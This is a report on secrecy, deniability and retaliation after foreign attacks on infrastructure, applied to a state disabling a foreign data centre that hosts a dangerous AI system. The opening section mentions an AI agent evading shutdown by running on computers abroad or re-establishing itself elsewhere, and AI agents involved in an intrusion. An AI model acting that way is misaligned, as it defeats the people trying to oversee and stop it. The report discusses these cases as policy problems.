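# Secrecy, face-saving and retaliation after foreign interference with national infrastructure

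## Secrecy, acknowledgement and escalation: the basic ideas

When one state bombs, sabotages or hacks another's infrastructure, it can claim the act, deny it, keep silent, or tell the other government in private. Scholars of covert action have asked whether that choice affects how the injured state responds, mostly in the context of wars, air strikes, sabotage and hacking. A government would face the same choice if it disabled a data centre abroad because it believed that the AI system running there was dangerous or out of control. The host country might retaliate less if nobody admitted anything, or an open explanation might do more to calm it.

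In this report, the acting state is the government that interferes, and the target state is the one whose infrastructure it interferes with. The target state is also called the host state when the infrastructure is a data centre on its territory. A takedown is any action that disables a data centre, or the AI system in it, for any length of time. Bombing the building counts, and so does a cyber operation that stops the servers for an afternoon.

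At home a government has laws and courts to work with, although they may be slow. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, set out six steps for stopping an AI system inside the United States, from monitoring it, through revoking its credentials and shutting down the model, to disconnecting the building from the electricity grid. They concluded that American authorities could not lawfully take the last step fast enough. A bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would make the top AI companies build a shutdown switch and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it, as Stan (2026) reported in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*. But one reason Colgan and colleagues give for why cutting the power might fail is that the AI agent could be using computers outside US jurisdiction. There, a government can ask the host state to act,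 or it can act without permission. (It may also act for nothing: if the agent can re-establish itself on other machines faster than anyone can find it and shut it down, they think that pulling the plug is unlikely to work.)

### Three things that "secret" can mean

People call an operation secret when nobody notices it, when nobody knows who did it, or when the government behind it won't admit it. No state was behind the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but the case shows that an intrusion can be detected, traced and admitted at different times. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July 2026. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July and connected it to the intrusion. On 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI said publicly that its own AI agents were involved.

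Interference with computers can be hard to detect because an attack can look like an ordinary fault. In November 2026 disruptions hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. The US Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, passed on a contact's view that a superintelligent AI might be responsible, while saying that he was 98 per cent certain the incidents were not cyberattacks. The causes that IBTimes UK reported were a router installation at the aviation agency, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase and a network-capacity problem at Microsoft. Engineers could also easily mistake an attack for a fault, and might spend days looking for a faulty cooling pump in a data centre that a foreign intelligence service had crippled.

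An attack can be obvious even when no one knows who carried it out. In October 2026 hackers attacked the refrigeration systems of some 150 to 200 Intermarché supermarkets and nearly 100 Coopérative U outlets in France, and by early November they had also attacked shops in Sweden, Estonia, Ireland and several other countries. KJZZ's *A new cold war* (2026) described the hackers as still unidentified. After a similar attack on an Israeli food plant in May, the head of the firm that investigated it was confident that Iranian military hackers were responsible, partly because of forensic data and partly because the hackers had said so. Investigators can be more or less confident about who was responsible, and a private investigator may become confident before any government makes a public attribution, which is an open statement naming those responsible.

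Admitting an act is a political decision, and it can come long after others know who was responsible. For this reason, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, distinguish deniability from uncertainty. Uncertainty is about how sure observers are of who did it. Deniability is about the political conditions that let a state deny its part in an act, whether or not others are certain of it. A state can create those conditions by using a deniable actor, such as an armed group that it sponsors, or deniable means, such as a cyber operation that few outsiders understand. It can deny its part with a statement or by staying silent.

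This is looser than the older official idea. Prados's *Covert Operations* treats a US National Security Council directive of June 1948 as the formal definition. The directive required planners to hide American responsibility from any unauthorised person and to ensure that the government could "plausibly deny" it if the operation came to light. Sukin and Hedgecock's examples include denials that were not plausible at all.

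### Covert, nominally covert and overt action

The sponsor of a covert action intends its role to stay hidden or unacknowledged. US law has a similar test, which the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* quotes as the government's intention that its role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly". This test does not separate hiding who was responsible from declining to admit it. It also depends on intention, so an operation presumably remains covert action in law after a newspaper exposes it. American military doctrine uses a separate word, "clandestine", for operations that conceal the activity itself, according to the 2018 edition of the same guide.

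An action is nominally covert if its sponsor does not acknowledge it, even though public evidence clearly points to the sponsor. An overt action is one that its sponsor openly claims.

| Kind of action | Do outsiders notice the act? | Do they know who did it? | Does the author admit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert | Sometimes | The public does not; rival leaders may | No |
| Nominally covert | Yes | Yes, from public evidence | No |
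| Overt | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Outside powers acted covertly in the Korean War, joining the fighting while ostensibly hiding their part in it. The political scientist Austin Carson studied this case in his book *Secret Wars*, and an essay on the CIA's website, *Covert Action Reconsidered*, summarises it. If Iran was behind the 2019 attacks on Saudi oil facilities, as Sukin and Hedgecock hold, its position afterwards was nominally covert, because it denied involvement despite video evidence to the contrary and the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen aligned with Iran, claimed credit. The Ukrainian drone strikes of October 2026 on three data centres belonging to Yandex, the Russian internet company, were overt, since President Zelenskyy did not hide them. He suggested afterwards that they had reduced bot activity on social media, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks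 on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, though others soon disputed the claim.

An operation can change category after the event. The United States at first denied its part in the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, then admitted it. Israel waited more than a decade to acknowledge its 2007 strike on al-Kibar, a nuclear facility in Syria. Most such changes are from silence or denial to acknowledgement, because a government can't make people forget an attack it has announced. A state that is unsure whether to acknowledge an operation therefore has some reason to start with silence, provided it expects the silence to hold.

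### Who knows, and who else knows

Each of these questions is about what somebody knows, and the answer can differ between audiences. After a takedown, at least five audiences matter: the host state's leaders, its public, its armed forces, the governments of third states, and the acting state's public.

The host's leaders usually know the most because they see the intelligence reports, but they may not be able to share them. Sukin and Hedgecock point out that a government that publicly proves who hacked it can draw attention to weaknesses it hasn't yet repaired, or reveal how it caught the intruder. If it withholds the proof, the public hears only an accusation on a technical subject that few people can judge, and some will believe the accused state's denial. Once the public believes the accusation, leaders face a different sort of pressure, including audience costs, the political damage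 a leader suffers at home for making a public threat or commitment and then backing down.

The armed forces are somewhere in between. An air-defence crew that tracked incoming drones knows about them whatever the ministry announces. Sukin and Hedgecock cite research that found military officers and officer cadets more hawkish than civilians, so a leader who hides an attack from the public may still face pressure from the general staff to respond with force.

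Third states have their own satellites and intelligence services, and their opinion can restrain either side. Deniability lowers the chance that they will hold the attack against the acting state. If they believe its denial, they may also blame the target for retaliating against a state they think is innocent. The acting state's own public is easier to overlook, but a democratic government that disabled a foreign data centre would face voters who object to the operation and others who might support it strongly enough to make backing down difficult.

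Rival leaders sometimes both know about a foreign intervention that they keep from their publics. Carson found this in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan, where outside powers supplied weapons or even fought each other, and neither side publicised what both knew. The ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*, a scholarly discussion of Carson's book, calls such interventions "open secrets". Carson argues that this shared silence keeps domestic hawks out of the debate, which leaves both governments room for restraint. Governments may also have other motives. The Hudson Institute's *Secret Wars*, a review of the book, notes that a government shows its weakness if it complains about an attack and then does little about it, and that some governments fear alarming a dovish public more than rousing a hawkish one.

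Taking down a data centre involves people who play little part in those wars. The operator's engineers will probably notice the problem before any minister does, and customers notice when their services stop. The operator may also be a foreign company with its own reasons to talk. After Iranian drones hit its Gulf sites in March 2026, for example, Amazon Web Services described the damage in an alert to customers. So the two governments may not be the only ones who decide whether a takedown stays secret.

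The acting state can also choose whom it admits an operation to. Private notice here means telling the host government what the state did and why, without telling the public. Such an operation would still count as covert or nominally covert in the table above, because the public gets no admission, but the host's leaders would know for certain who did it.

### What counts as escalation

Sukin and Hedgecock define escalation more narrowly than ordinary speech does, where it can mean any worsening of a quarrel. They use a definition from a 2008 RAND study by Forrest Morgan and colleagues, in which an action escalates when it "crosses thresholds considered significant by one or more of the participants". A territorial border can be such a threshold, and so can the step from cyber operations to armed force. Because only one participant has to consider the threshold significant, a takedown meets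 the definition if the host state regards it as an attack on its soil, even if the acting state thinks of it as an emergency safety measure that crosses no line.

Strategists often picture the options as a ladder. Herman Kahn's 1965 version had 44 rungs, with economic measures on the second. For a host state responding to a takedown, five rungs are enough. At the bottom, it does nothing. Next, it can protest, which is easy and commits it to little. Above that, it can impose sanctions, then mount a cyber operation of its own, perhaps against the acting state's data centres. The top rung here is an armed strike.

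The order is rough, since a cyber operation that shut down hospitals would be worse than many small air strikes, and states disagree about which thresholds are important. Visibility also affects the ranking. Sukin and Hedgecock, drawing on surveys of political elites in the United States, Singapore and India, treat two equally damaging attacks as different in intensity if one is more deniable. The target of the response matters too, since a strike on a group of hired hackers is a smaller step than a strike on the government that hired them.

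A takedown can be "escalatory" in two senses. It can make the host state more likely to retaliate, or to escalate when it does, and it can make the retaliation more intense, meaning more damaging and visible. Suppose, with invented figures, that a quiet takedown drew some response six times in ten, nearly always a protest or a small hack, while an announced one drew a response three times in ten, but a third of those responses were armed strikes. Announcing would be better judged by the number of responses, but someone worried about war would prefer to keep quiet, because an announcement would carry a one-in-ten chance of an armed strike. Sukin and Hedgecock argue that deniable attacks do have these opposite effects, making escalation more likely and retaliation milder.

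In their scheme, a response is escalation when it crosses a threshold above the original act. An armed strike in answer to a cyberattack counts, as does hitting the sponsor in answer to an attack by its proxy, but an armed strike in answer to an armed strike is proportional. A host state that bombed something in return for a bombed data centre would not have escalated, even though the two countries would be exchanging armed strikes. A low rate of "escalation" after violent attacks is therefore not very reassuring, and any comparison of quiet and open takedowns has to use cases with the same method of attack.

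### What there is to go on

The evidence comes from archives, case studies and survey experiments. Archives are the best source for what leaders knew and told each other privately, but they cover old conflicts, and only the governments that have opened their files. Case studies can cover more recent events, but they miss operations that stayed completely secret. Governments also probably choose secrecy where they expect it to work, so these cases make it look more effective than it would be in general.

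In a survey experiment, researchers describe an invented attack, randomly vary one detail (such as who did it or whether they denied it) and compare the responses people prefer. Sukin and Hedgecock ran one with 735 cadets at the US Military Academy, partly because escalation after real covert operations is hard to observe. The method is good at isolating the effect of a denial, but respondents are answering a questionnaire and don't face a real attack or the risk of war.

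None of this evidence concerns a state disabling another's data centre to stop an uncontrolled AI system. There was no public record of such a takedown up to early December 2026, although an undetected one would not appear there. The nearest events are the strikes on data centres in Russia and the Gulf, which are similar mostly in their target. Ukraine hit Yandex in retaliation for Russian strikes on its own data centres. Nobody needed to fear a runaway Russian system, either. The Council on Foreign Relations cites an estimate from a Kremlin-aligned university that Russia lags the United States and China in AI by as much as three to five years. Ukraine and Russia were also already at war, so Russia's reaction is a poor guide to what a host state would do in peacetime.

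## How an unacknowledged attack leaves room for restraint

Governments that catch a rival secretly fighting in someone else's war have often kept quiet about it, even though exposing the rival would be a propaganda victory. Carson thinks they do this because both sides fear a larger war, meaning one that spreads across a region or in which major powers openly fight each other on a large scale. Hawks at home may push leaders into such a war, or leaders may misjudge how far the other side intends to go. Carson argued that secrecy helps with both problems in *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), an article on Korea, and later in *Secret Wars*.

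### Carson's theory step by step

1. An outside power joins a local war and hides its part from the public, for example by dressing its soldiers in another country's uniforms.
2. The rival power finds out anyway. Carson holds that major powers almost always detect each other's covert interventions.
3. The rival's leaders could publish what they know and embarrass the intervener. But hawks in their own country would then hear of it too, and would demand retaliation.
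4. If the leaders fear a larger war more than they want the propaganda, they keep quiet. Carson calls this "tacit collusion": the rivals keep the same secret without any agreement, because both want to limit the conflict.
5. The intervener sees that its rival knows and is saying nothing, and concludes that the rival wants limits too.

Carson's analogy comes from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared social life to a theatre. People behave one way on stage and another backstage, and even rivals help each other keep the show going. Winter-Levy (2019), in *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*, explains that the performance is a limited war and the audience is the public at home. Two great powers can shoot at each other out of public view as long as the war the public sees still looks local.

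By the book's own count, the theory correctly explains both what the governments did and why in 12 of 16 interventions. That is a respectable result, though the person who devised the theory also judged the cases.

### Soviet pilots over Korea

On 1 November 1950, swept-wing jets flown by Russians surprised United Nations aircraft over the Yalu River, which separates North Korea from China. The historian Kathryn Weathersby explains in American RadioWorks' *Avoiding World War III* that Stalin had not wanted to send anyone because he feared war with the United States. But China was moving an army into Korea across the Yalu bridges and had no air force to protect them.

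Stalin tried to hide the Soviet pilots he sent to fight in the Korean War. They wore Chinese uniforms and flew planes with Chinese markings. They were ordered to keep away from UN-held territory, where a crashed plane would have given them away, and to use only a set of memorised Chinese words on the radio (Weathersby says Korean). Preble (2019), in *Covert Wars, To What End?*, repeats a Soviet veteran's account that the radio rule held until the first real dogfight, when the pilots forgot the Chinese commands and most of their Russian except the swear words.

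This was a large force to hide. John Schuessler, a reviewer in the ISSF roundtable, cites Carson's estimate of 40,000 to 70,000 Soviet personnel, including anti-aircraft crews, and says they took part in every major air battle from late 1950 until spring 1953. Soviet records credit them with shooting down 1,097 enemy aircraft.

American officials had suspected for some time that Soviet pilots were fighting in Korea. A top-secret intelligence report of 30 March 1951, *Russian pilots identified in Korean War* (1951), confirmed it. The US Air Force Security Service had intercepted urgent conversations in "excellent Russian" between fighter pilots and radar controllers on the ground, which analysts called the "first acceptable evidence" that Soviet pilots were in combat. They noted that the Soviet Union could intervene in the air on a large scale, but thought it would probably limit itself to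 protecting Chinese and North Korean supply lines. Within five months of the first dogfight, American officials therefore knew who the pilots were and had a fair idea of how limited their mission was. They may have inferred those limits more from where the planes flew than from the pilots' uniforms.

By 1952 American intelligence agencies were writing of a "de facto air war" between the UN and the Soviet Union, and the CIA estimated that up to 30,000 Russians were involved. The government still said nothing in public. Weathersby argues that Truman deliberately went along with the fiction of Chinese pilots because the truth would have led Americans to demand war with the Soviet Union. Paul Nitze, who ran the State Department's Policy Planning Staff at the time, later gave the same reason. Another State Department official, John Davies, had already guessed that Moscow would be careful because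 it knew it was playing with "the volatile fire of American democracy".

Both governments benefited from their silence. Stalin got air cover for the bridges without an open war, although the disguise meant his pilots could not support the troops at the front. Truman kept the war inside Korea, but he gave up a propaganda victory and left the American public ignorant of whom its airmen were fighting. He also gained some freedom from Congress. Preble quotes a State Department memo which advised that the government should stay free to take limited military action against Soviet forces without a declaration of war. This was a less admirable reason for secrecy, and it would have applied even without pressure from hawks.

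The secret lasted far longer than the war. The Washington Times (2003) reported that the US Air Force's official history, published in 1983, still suggested the pilots had been Chinese. The documents came out much later, many of them in *Baptism By Fire*, a collection of more than 1,300 papers that the CIA released around the war's 60th anniversary.

Korea is a good illustration of tacit collusion, but it doesn't show that the silence prevented a war. Truman and Stalin both feared a third world war before Soviet pilots joined the fighting, and might have held back even after a disclosure. Preble offers a case in which disclosure did little. The Bush administration at first concealed Iran's support for insurgents in Iraq, then publicised it in 2007. Hundreds of American soldiers, if not thousands, had died as a result, yet Americans did not clamour for an attack on Iran. Preble concludes that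 the public is less hawkish than Carson supposes. That seems too strong as a general claim, since Americans in 2007 were tired of the war they already had. Carson's theory also requires only that leaders expect an outcry, even if they are wrong. Nitze's worry is therefore enough to explain why Washington kept quiet, whether or not disclosure would have led to war.

### Reputation, insult and uncertainty

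Suppose a host state's largest data centre shuts down, and its intelligence service traces the cause to a foreign government that has admitted nothing. The host state would find it easier to leave this attack unanswered than one the foreign government had publicly claimed.

One explanation is that the host wants other states to believe it responds to attacks, and an attacker who openly claims responsibility publicly tests that belief. The strategist Thomas Schelling remarked that anyone who is "publicly invited to play chicken" and declines has already played. If the attacker admits nothing, the host can pretend not to know who did it. Even if nobody believes this, the attacker's denial makes the attack look less like a dare, because it suggests that the attacker did not intend to challenge the host.

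Staying silent protects the host's reputation with onlookers much better than its reputation with the attacker, who may well guess that the host knows and did nothing. In an interview, E-International Relations' *Austin Carson* (2019), Carson concedes that collusion probably creates a moral hazard, because a government that expects its rival to keep the secret may be more willing to intervene in the first place. A host that stays silent about one attack could therefore invite another.

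Insult is separate from reputation, although the two usually come together. People feel humiliated when they think someone has lowered their status on purpose, and humiliated people will accept more harm to get revenge than it is worth to them in practical terms. An attacker that tries to hide seems to be showing some respect. But a ridiculous denial could also be insulting, because it treats the listener as a fool. Those who see concealment as respectful reply that anyone who sees through the lie can also see that it is meant to avoid a confrontation. Much probably depends on the manner, since a curt "no comment" is less insulting than a smirk.

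The last route is uncertainty, because people hesitate to retaliate when they might hit the wrong country. This matters most for the public and for third states, which have to rely on somebody else's evidence, and least for leaders with good intelligence. Truman had the radio intercepts, so doubt about who was flying the planes can't explain his restraint. Doubt could have a much greater effect after a cyber operation, where the evidence is technical and a fault or a criminal gang is a believable explanation.

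Researchers have tried to measure the three effects separately in survey experiments. The distinction is useful because the effects fail under different conditions. Better forensic work removes uncertainty about who was responsible, but it does not turn a denied attack into a public challenge. A private admission to the host country's leaders would also end their uncertainty, but they would still not have to respond in front of an audience.

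### Secrecy as a signal of limited aims

Secrecy can also signal restraint to the rival's leaders. Abram Shulsky's review of Carson's *Secret Wars* in the *Naval War College Review* (2019) explains that an intervener that hides its role has to send a smaller force with fewer kinds of weapons, supply it less efficiently, and forgo credit for standing by its allies. A government willing to do anything to win wouldn't accept these handicaps, so a rival who notices them can infer that the intervener wants to keep the war small. The rival can show similar restraint by not exploiting the intervention once it detects it. Carson thinks that exposing the intervention would instead signal that the government doing so doesn't care much about keeping the war limited.

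Carson and Keren Yarhi-Milo argue in *Covert Communication* (2017), using American operations in Angola and Afghanistan, that covert action can also be a credible sign of resolve. A secret operation uses up resources and risks both counter-escalation and trouble at home, and the audience that matters usually detects it. Combined with Carson's own theory, the message is something like "we care about this, but not enough to fight you openly". In his reply to the ISSF reviewers, Carson saw this pattern in the clashes between Iran and the United States in 2019 and 2020, where he thought covert reactions could be read as a wish to calm things down and overt ones as an invitation to expand the conflict.

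Secrecy doesn't always convey restraint. The target may fail to detect the operation, or may detect it and blame somebody else. It may also take the secrecy as a sign that the attacker is preparing a surprise, which would be just as good a reason to hide. Carson uses China's entry into the Korean War as an example of secrecy for military advantage, and that intervention turned out to be enormous. China was hiding the approach of an army in the autumn of 1950, at the same time as the Soviet Union was hiding its own involvement in order to keep it small.

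A government can also expand its aims while keeping its involvement secret. In the early 1980s Washington concealed its aid to Afghan rebels because it feared that the Soviet Union would attack Pakistan, through which the weapons passed. Preble describes how Reagan approved more sophisticated weapons in March 1985 and the goal changed from harassing the Soviet army to forcing it out. The administration still concealed some of what it did, so a Soviet analyst would have been wrong to infer from the continued secrecy that American aims had not changed.

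How a state interprets a covert act also depends on who carried it out. Carson told E-International Relations that a rise in covert aid to Saudi operations in Yemen could mean many more things under Trump than under George W. Bush or Obama, because Trump was so unpredictable. A host state would also have little experience to help it interpret a data-centre takedown. An unacknowledged cyber operation that shut down a large computing site might look like an emergency measure against a dangerous AI system, or just as easily like the opening move of a wider attack, and the host could not tell which from the attacker's silence alone.

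### Other reasons why governments hide

Carson doesn't claim that fear of escalation explains all secrecy in war. The older literature has two simpler explanations: secrecy gives soldiers an advantage, and it lets leaders bypass voters who would oppose the operation. Three more recent arguments are closer alternatives to Carson's.

In *Feigning Compliance* (2019), Michael Poznansky argues that governments hide their interventions mainly because of international law. States have accepted a rule against intervening in each other's affairs, so a government without a recognised excuse, such as self-defence, hides its role to avoid being caught breaking the rule. It can act openly if it has a good legal case. Lindsey O'Rourke, who collected 64 covert American attempts at regime change between 1947 and 1989, agrees with Carson that secrecy can make retaliation less likely because it avoids directly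 challenging the rival's reputation. But she also stresses the intervener's own reputation. Secrecy lets a government behave hypocritically, and Washington had good reason to want that, since 44 of the 64 operations supported authoritarian forces.

Governments accused of cyber operations often neither confirm nor deny responsibility. Joseph Brown and Tanisha Fazal (2021) argue that this vagueness helps keep a crisis stable and also leaves the accused state under suspicion, which it may welcome because rivals who suspect it will think more highly of its abilities.

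These arguments imply different expectations about when a state hides its role in an attack and how its target responds. The right-hand column below is an inference from the logic of each argument.

| Explanation | When a state hides its role | What the target should want to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of escalation (Carson) | When open action could start a larger war | Often keep the secret |
| Breach of law (Poznansky) | When it has no accepted legal excuse | Expose the breach |
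| Hypocrisy (O'Rourke) | When the act contradicts its stated values | Expose the hypocrisy |
| Useful suspicion (Brown and Fazal) | When it wants rivals to suspect it without having an admission | Accuse it, or settle for suspicion |
| Opposition at home | When its own voters would object | Tell those voters |

In the Korean case, it is hard to tell from Soviet secrecy whether Moscow was protecting its image as a friend of peace or trying to avoid a war, since it had reason to do both. American silence is more informative. If Stalin was hiding Soviet involvement to avoid embarrassment, Truman should have wanted to embarrass him by exposing it, but he didn't. The fear of looking weak, which Shulsky also raises, complicates this inference. Truman may have kept quiet partly because he had already decided not to fight the Soviet Union and didn't want to advertise that decision.

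A government's motive for hiding an attack affects how the other side will interpret its silence. If a state disables a foreign data centre and says nothing, a host government that thinks like Carson may see restraint, while one that thinks like Poznansky will see a government that knows it has no legal case, and may feel even more entitled to respond.

### When tacit collusion breaks down

An unacknowledged attack leaves room for restraint only if both governments want to limit the conflict. Schuessler sees a tension in Carson's argument, which requires a large war to be so terrible that every major power wants to avoid it, yet so hard to avoid that they all go to great lengths to do so. He asks why hawks would have so much influence if everyone agreed that such a war would be a disaster. He suspects that governments fought the wars Carson studies in secret because the stakes were moderate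 enough that they could accept losing, and he would not expect the same behaviour in a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. Carson replied that wars can also escalate by accident, through retaliation with unintended consequences. That explains how leaders can fear a war that none of them wants, but it does not answer the point about Taiwan. A host state that regarded advanced AI as vital to its survival might have stakes closer to those in a war over Taiwan than to those in Korea.

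The secret also has to stay within a small circle. Jessica Weeks, another ISSF reviewer, pointed out that this is awkward for elected leaders. If they answer a threat in secret, they appear to be doing nothing, and if the secret leaks, they appear to have deceived the voters. She found only one significant covert intervention by a democracy in the book that had no open operation alongside it, the American one in Afghanistan from 1980. Carson accepted much of this. He noted that Johnson fought openly in Vietnam and secretly in Laos, so that voters could see him doing something, and that a leader can brief hawkish legislators behind closed doors. A host state's leader who concealed an attack and then had to explain why would face the same difficulty.

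Weeks went further and asked whether the type of government might explain the whole pattern. Autocrats may take more risks and also find secrets easier to keep, in which case risk and secrecy would go together without one causing the other. Carson answered that Hitler, Brezhnev and Truman all used covert intervention, and that both Nazi Germany and the United States kept their rivals' secrets. This is a fair reply to the claim that only autocracies do these things, but it doesn't show that democracies and autocracies do them equally often.

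Limiting who knows about a covert attack has probably become harder since Carson's main cases. Winter-Levy complains that Carson's book contains little about commercial satellite images, smartphones and groups such as Bellingcat, whose researchers identified the Russian agents suspected of poisoning the former spy Sergei Skripal in Britain. Carson expects governments to rely more on nominally covert action. He concedes that wide press coverage weakens the restraining effect but doesn't think it removes it.

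Finally, the operation has to be small enough to hide or at least deny. Dan Reiter observed in the ISSF roundtable that China could not have rescued North Korea with a discreet force in 1950. It needed a huge army, so it had to accept the risk of an open war. Beijing could call the troops "volunteers", but no one could have overlooked them. The Soviet pilots were easier to hide. A brief server failure is likewise easier to hide or deny than a bombed building.

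### From a third country's war to the target's own soil

Carson told E-International Relations that his theory covers sustained covert campaigns by outside powers in limited wars that could plausibly grow. He said secrecy in peacetime covert action or isolated raids "is often driven by other considerations". He mentioned American special-forces raids into Pakistan and drone strikes in Yemen, where the reasons for secrecy were sometimes operational and sometimes related to domestic politics in Pakistan or Yemen. A takedown would most likely be an isolated raid in peacetime, so it would fall outside the theory as Carson states it.

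He has good reason to be cautious. In Korea, Russian pilots could believably be passed off as Chinese, and the war explained why planes were being lost. A host state at peace has to find another explanation for a disabled data centre, such as an accident or a criminal attack. The Soviet Union and the United States also both had something to hide, month after month, and either could have answered a disclosure with one of its own. After a takedown, only the acting state has a secret. The host could keep it, but would get much less in return unless the acting state offered compensation or promised not to do it again.

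The fighting in Korea left the Soviet and American homelands almost untouched, and secrecy helped to keep it that way. The one exception came in October 1950, when two American jets strafed a Soviet airfield about 60 miles north of the Korean border and damaged the aircraft parked there. It didn't start a war. But the pilots had made a navigational error, and the Americans punished them for it, so the incident is weak evidence of how Moscow would have responded to a deliberate attack. A takedown would be a deliberate attack on a rival's homeland, which both governments were trying to prevent in Korea.

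The reputation, insult and uncertainty routes depend less on where the attack happens. If the public hasn't already found out, a leader can pretend not to know who attacked a building in the capital, just as he can with who is flying a fighter over the Yalu. This is harder when the victims are his own citizens and the wreckage is on his own land. Syria's subdued reaction to Israel's 2007 strike on its reactor suggests that it is possible, although a secret site in a dictatorship is among the easiest targets to keep quiet about.

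## How public exposure creates pressure to retaliate

Once newspapers report that a foreign government has disabled one of the country's data centres, people can see and judge a leader's decision to do nothing. Political scientists have mostly studied this kind of pressure as audience costs, and the usual argument that exposure is dangerous draws on their work. But audience-cost theory is about leaders who fail to carry out their own threats. It may not apply directly after an attack, because the leader of the attacked country may not have threatened anyone.

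### Fearon's theory of audience costs

In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon (1994) modelled a crisis as a contest of endurance between two states. At each moment, each leader can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down suffers political damage at home, and the damage grows the longer the public confrontation goes on.

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, distinguish audience costs from the loss of whatever the dispute is about. That loss is the same whenever a leader backs down, whereas audience costs build up during the crisis as leaders make public demands, issue threats or move troops.

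Backing down does a leader more political damage as a public confrontation escalates, so a leader who escalates in public shows the rival that he is serious. He can also trap himself. A leader who would have preferred to concede in the first week may later find that conceding would hurt him more than fighting. His rival then has good reason to give way, unless the rival is trapped too. If both are trapped before either notices, they can end up in a war over something that neither thought worth a war at the start.

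Fearon concluded that once a crisis has begun, the side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down, and that relative military strength has no direct effect. Leaders can see beforehand who is stronger, so they have already taken that into account in deciding whether to start a crisis. Fearon expected democracies to benefit most, since their voters can remove a leader who bluffs.

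The theory depends on publicity, because voters can't punish a leader for dropping a private threat they never knew about. Baum (2004) argued in *Going Private* that American presidents often give up the extra credibility of a public threat for this reason. When the stakes are modest and they aren't confident of winning a fight, they prefer to handle a crisis privately, partly because public scrutiny disproportionately increases the political damage from a bad outcome.

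### Pressure on a leader who has made no threat

When a foreign state cripples a data centre without warning, the attack starts the crisis, so the host government has not yet made any threats in it. The government therefore has nothing to back down from and, in Fearon's terms, faces no audience costs.

Exposure can still hurt a host government that drew a red line earlier. A president who announced last year that his country would treat any attack on its data centres as an act of war would appear to retreat if he said nothing now. This stretches the theory a little, since, as Snyder and Borghard point out, the research generally deals with threats made during a crisis, not commitments made long before it. Leaders also tend to draw their red lines vaguely. The Eisenhower administration promised to respond to aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing", which didn't commit it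 to very much. A host government with a vague red line could say that the outage wasn't the kind of attack it had meant.

Even without an earlier threat, the attack itself can also be a provocation, an act that people see as a deliberate challenge or insult. In *Coercion and Provocation*, Allan Dafoe, Sophia Hatz and Baobao Zhang (2021) examined why threats and force often seem to make a target more determined, even though they make holding out more harmful and so ought to make the target more willing to give in. They attributed this to concerns about reputation and honour, the same concerns that make a public dare harder to ignore than a denied attack.

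The Iran hostage crisis is a good example, which Snyder and Borghard traced through opinion polls. Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979. At first the American public rallied to President Carter, whose approval rating rose from 32 per cent to 61 per cent by early December. Seventy per cent opposed bombing Iran's main oil terminal even if Iran put the hostages on trial. By January, 58 per cent thought Carter should have taken stronger action. In a poll on 8 April 1980, 71 per cent agreed that the United States had been at the mercy of the Ayatollah and looked "weak and helpless", and 77 per cent called it a big mistake not to have given Iran an ultimatum within the first 72 hours.

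Carter's clearest threat of military action came nine days after that poll, and the failed rescue mission came a week after the threat. So the public's anger in the poll was not about his failure to carry out a threat. If anything, people blamed him for threatening too little. Snyder and Borghard found no direct complaints about a gap between his threats and his actions, although the pollsters never asked about one.

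The hostages were held for more than a year, which prolonged the humiliation, whereas a data centre might be running again within a week. Public anger after a takedown could therefore fade before it reached the level that Carter faced, unless the attack killed people or left ruins that could be filmed.

A provoked public may also want a response short of war. In July 1956 President Nasser of Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal, which a British- and French-owned company had run, and many Britons saw this as a blow to national honour. But when Gallup asked in August what Britain should do if negotiations failed, 47 per cent chose economic and political measures and 33 per cent chose military action.

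### When exposure changes the decision

The target's choice can be written as a simple inequality. Its leader retaliates if

$$D + A > C$$

where *D* is the deterrent value of responding, meaning the future attacks that a response would prevent; *A* is the domestic cost of visible inaction; and *C* is the expected cost of the conflict that follows, including the risk of a war. *A* covers both the embarrassment of abandoning a red line and the anger at an unanswered provocation. As long as the public doesn't know about the attack, *A* is close to zero.

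In a hypothetical case, a host state's intelligence service discovers that a foreign government disabled a data centre, and the leader considers an armed strike in return. He rates the strike's deterrent value at 4 and the expected harm from the resulting conflict at 7, on a single scale that covers lives, money and votes. While the attack is secret, he holds back. Then a newspaper publishes the story, and he judges that doing nothing would now do him 5 units of harm at home. Striking would avoid that harm, so its value rises to 9 and he orders it, although the damage, the culprit and the military balance have not changed.

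If *C* had been 12, he would have held back even after the story came out, and if it had been 3, he would have struck while the attack was still secret. Exposure alone changes the decision only when *C* lies between *D* and *D + A*. For a weak host facing a much stronger state, *C* may well be above that range, however angry its citizens are.

The example keeps *D* fixed, but exposure also lets third states see whether the host responds, which could make a response more valuable as deterrence. But a war can also lose a leader votes. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager and Vavreck (2011) pointed out that earlier audience-cost research had measured how much backing down hurts a leader without comparing it with the effect of going to war. Their two large survey experiments measured presidential approval at every outcome of a crisis, including war. The unpopularity of a war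 belongs in *C*. If a host leader expects voters to resent a war more than his silence, domestic politics gives him a reason to hold back.

### What experiments and past crises show about audience costs

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) provided the first direct evidence that voters punish leaders who make empty threats. American respondents read about a country that had sent its army to take over a neighbour. In one version the president stayed out, and in another he threatened to push the invaders back and then did nothing. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. The penalty appeared under a wide range of conditions and was larger when the president had escalated further before backing down.

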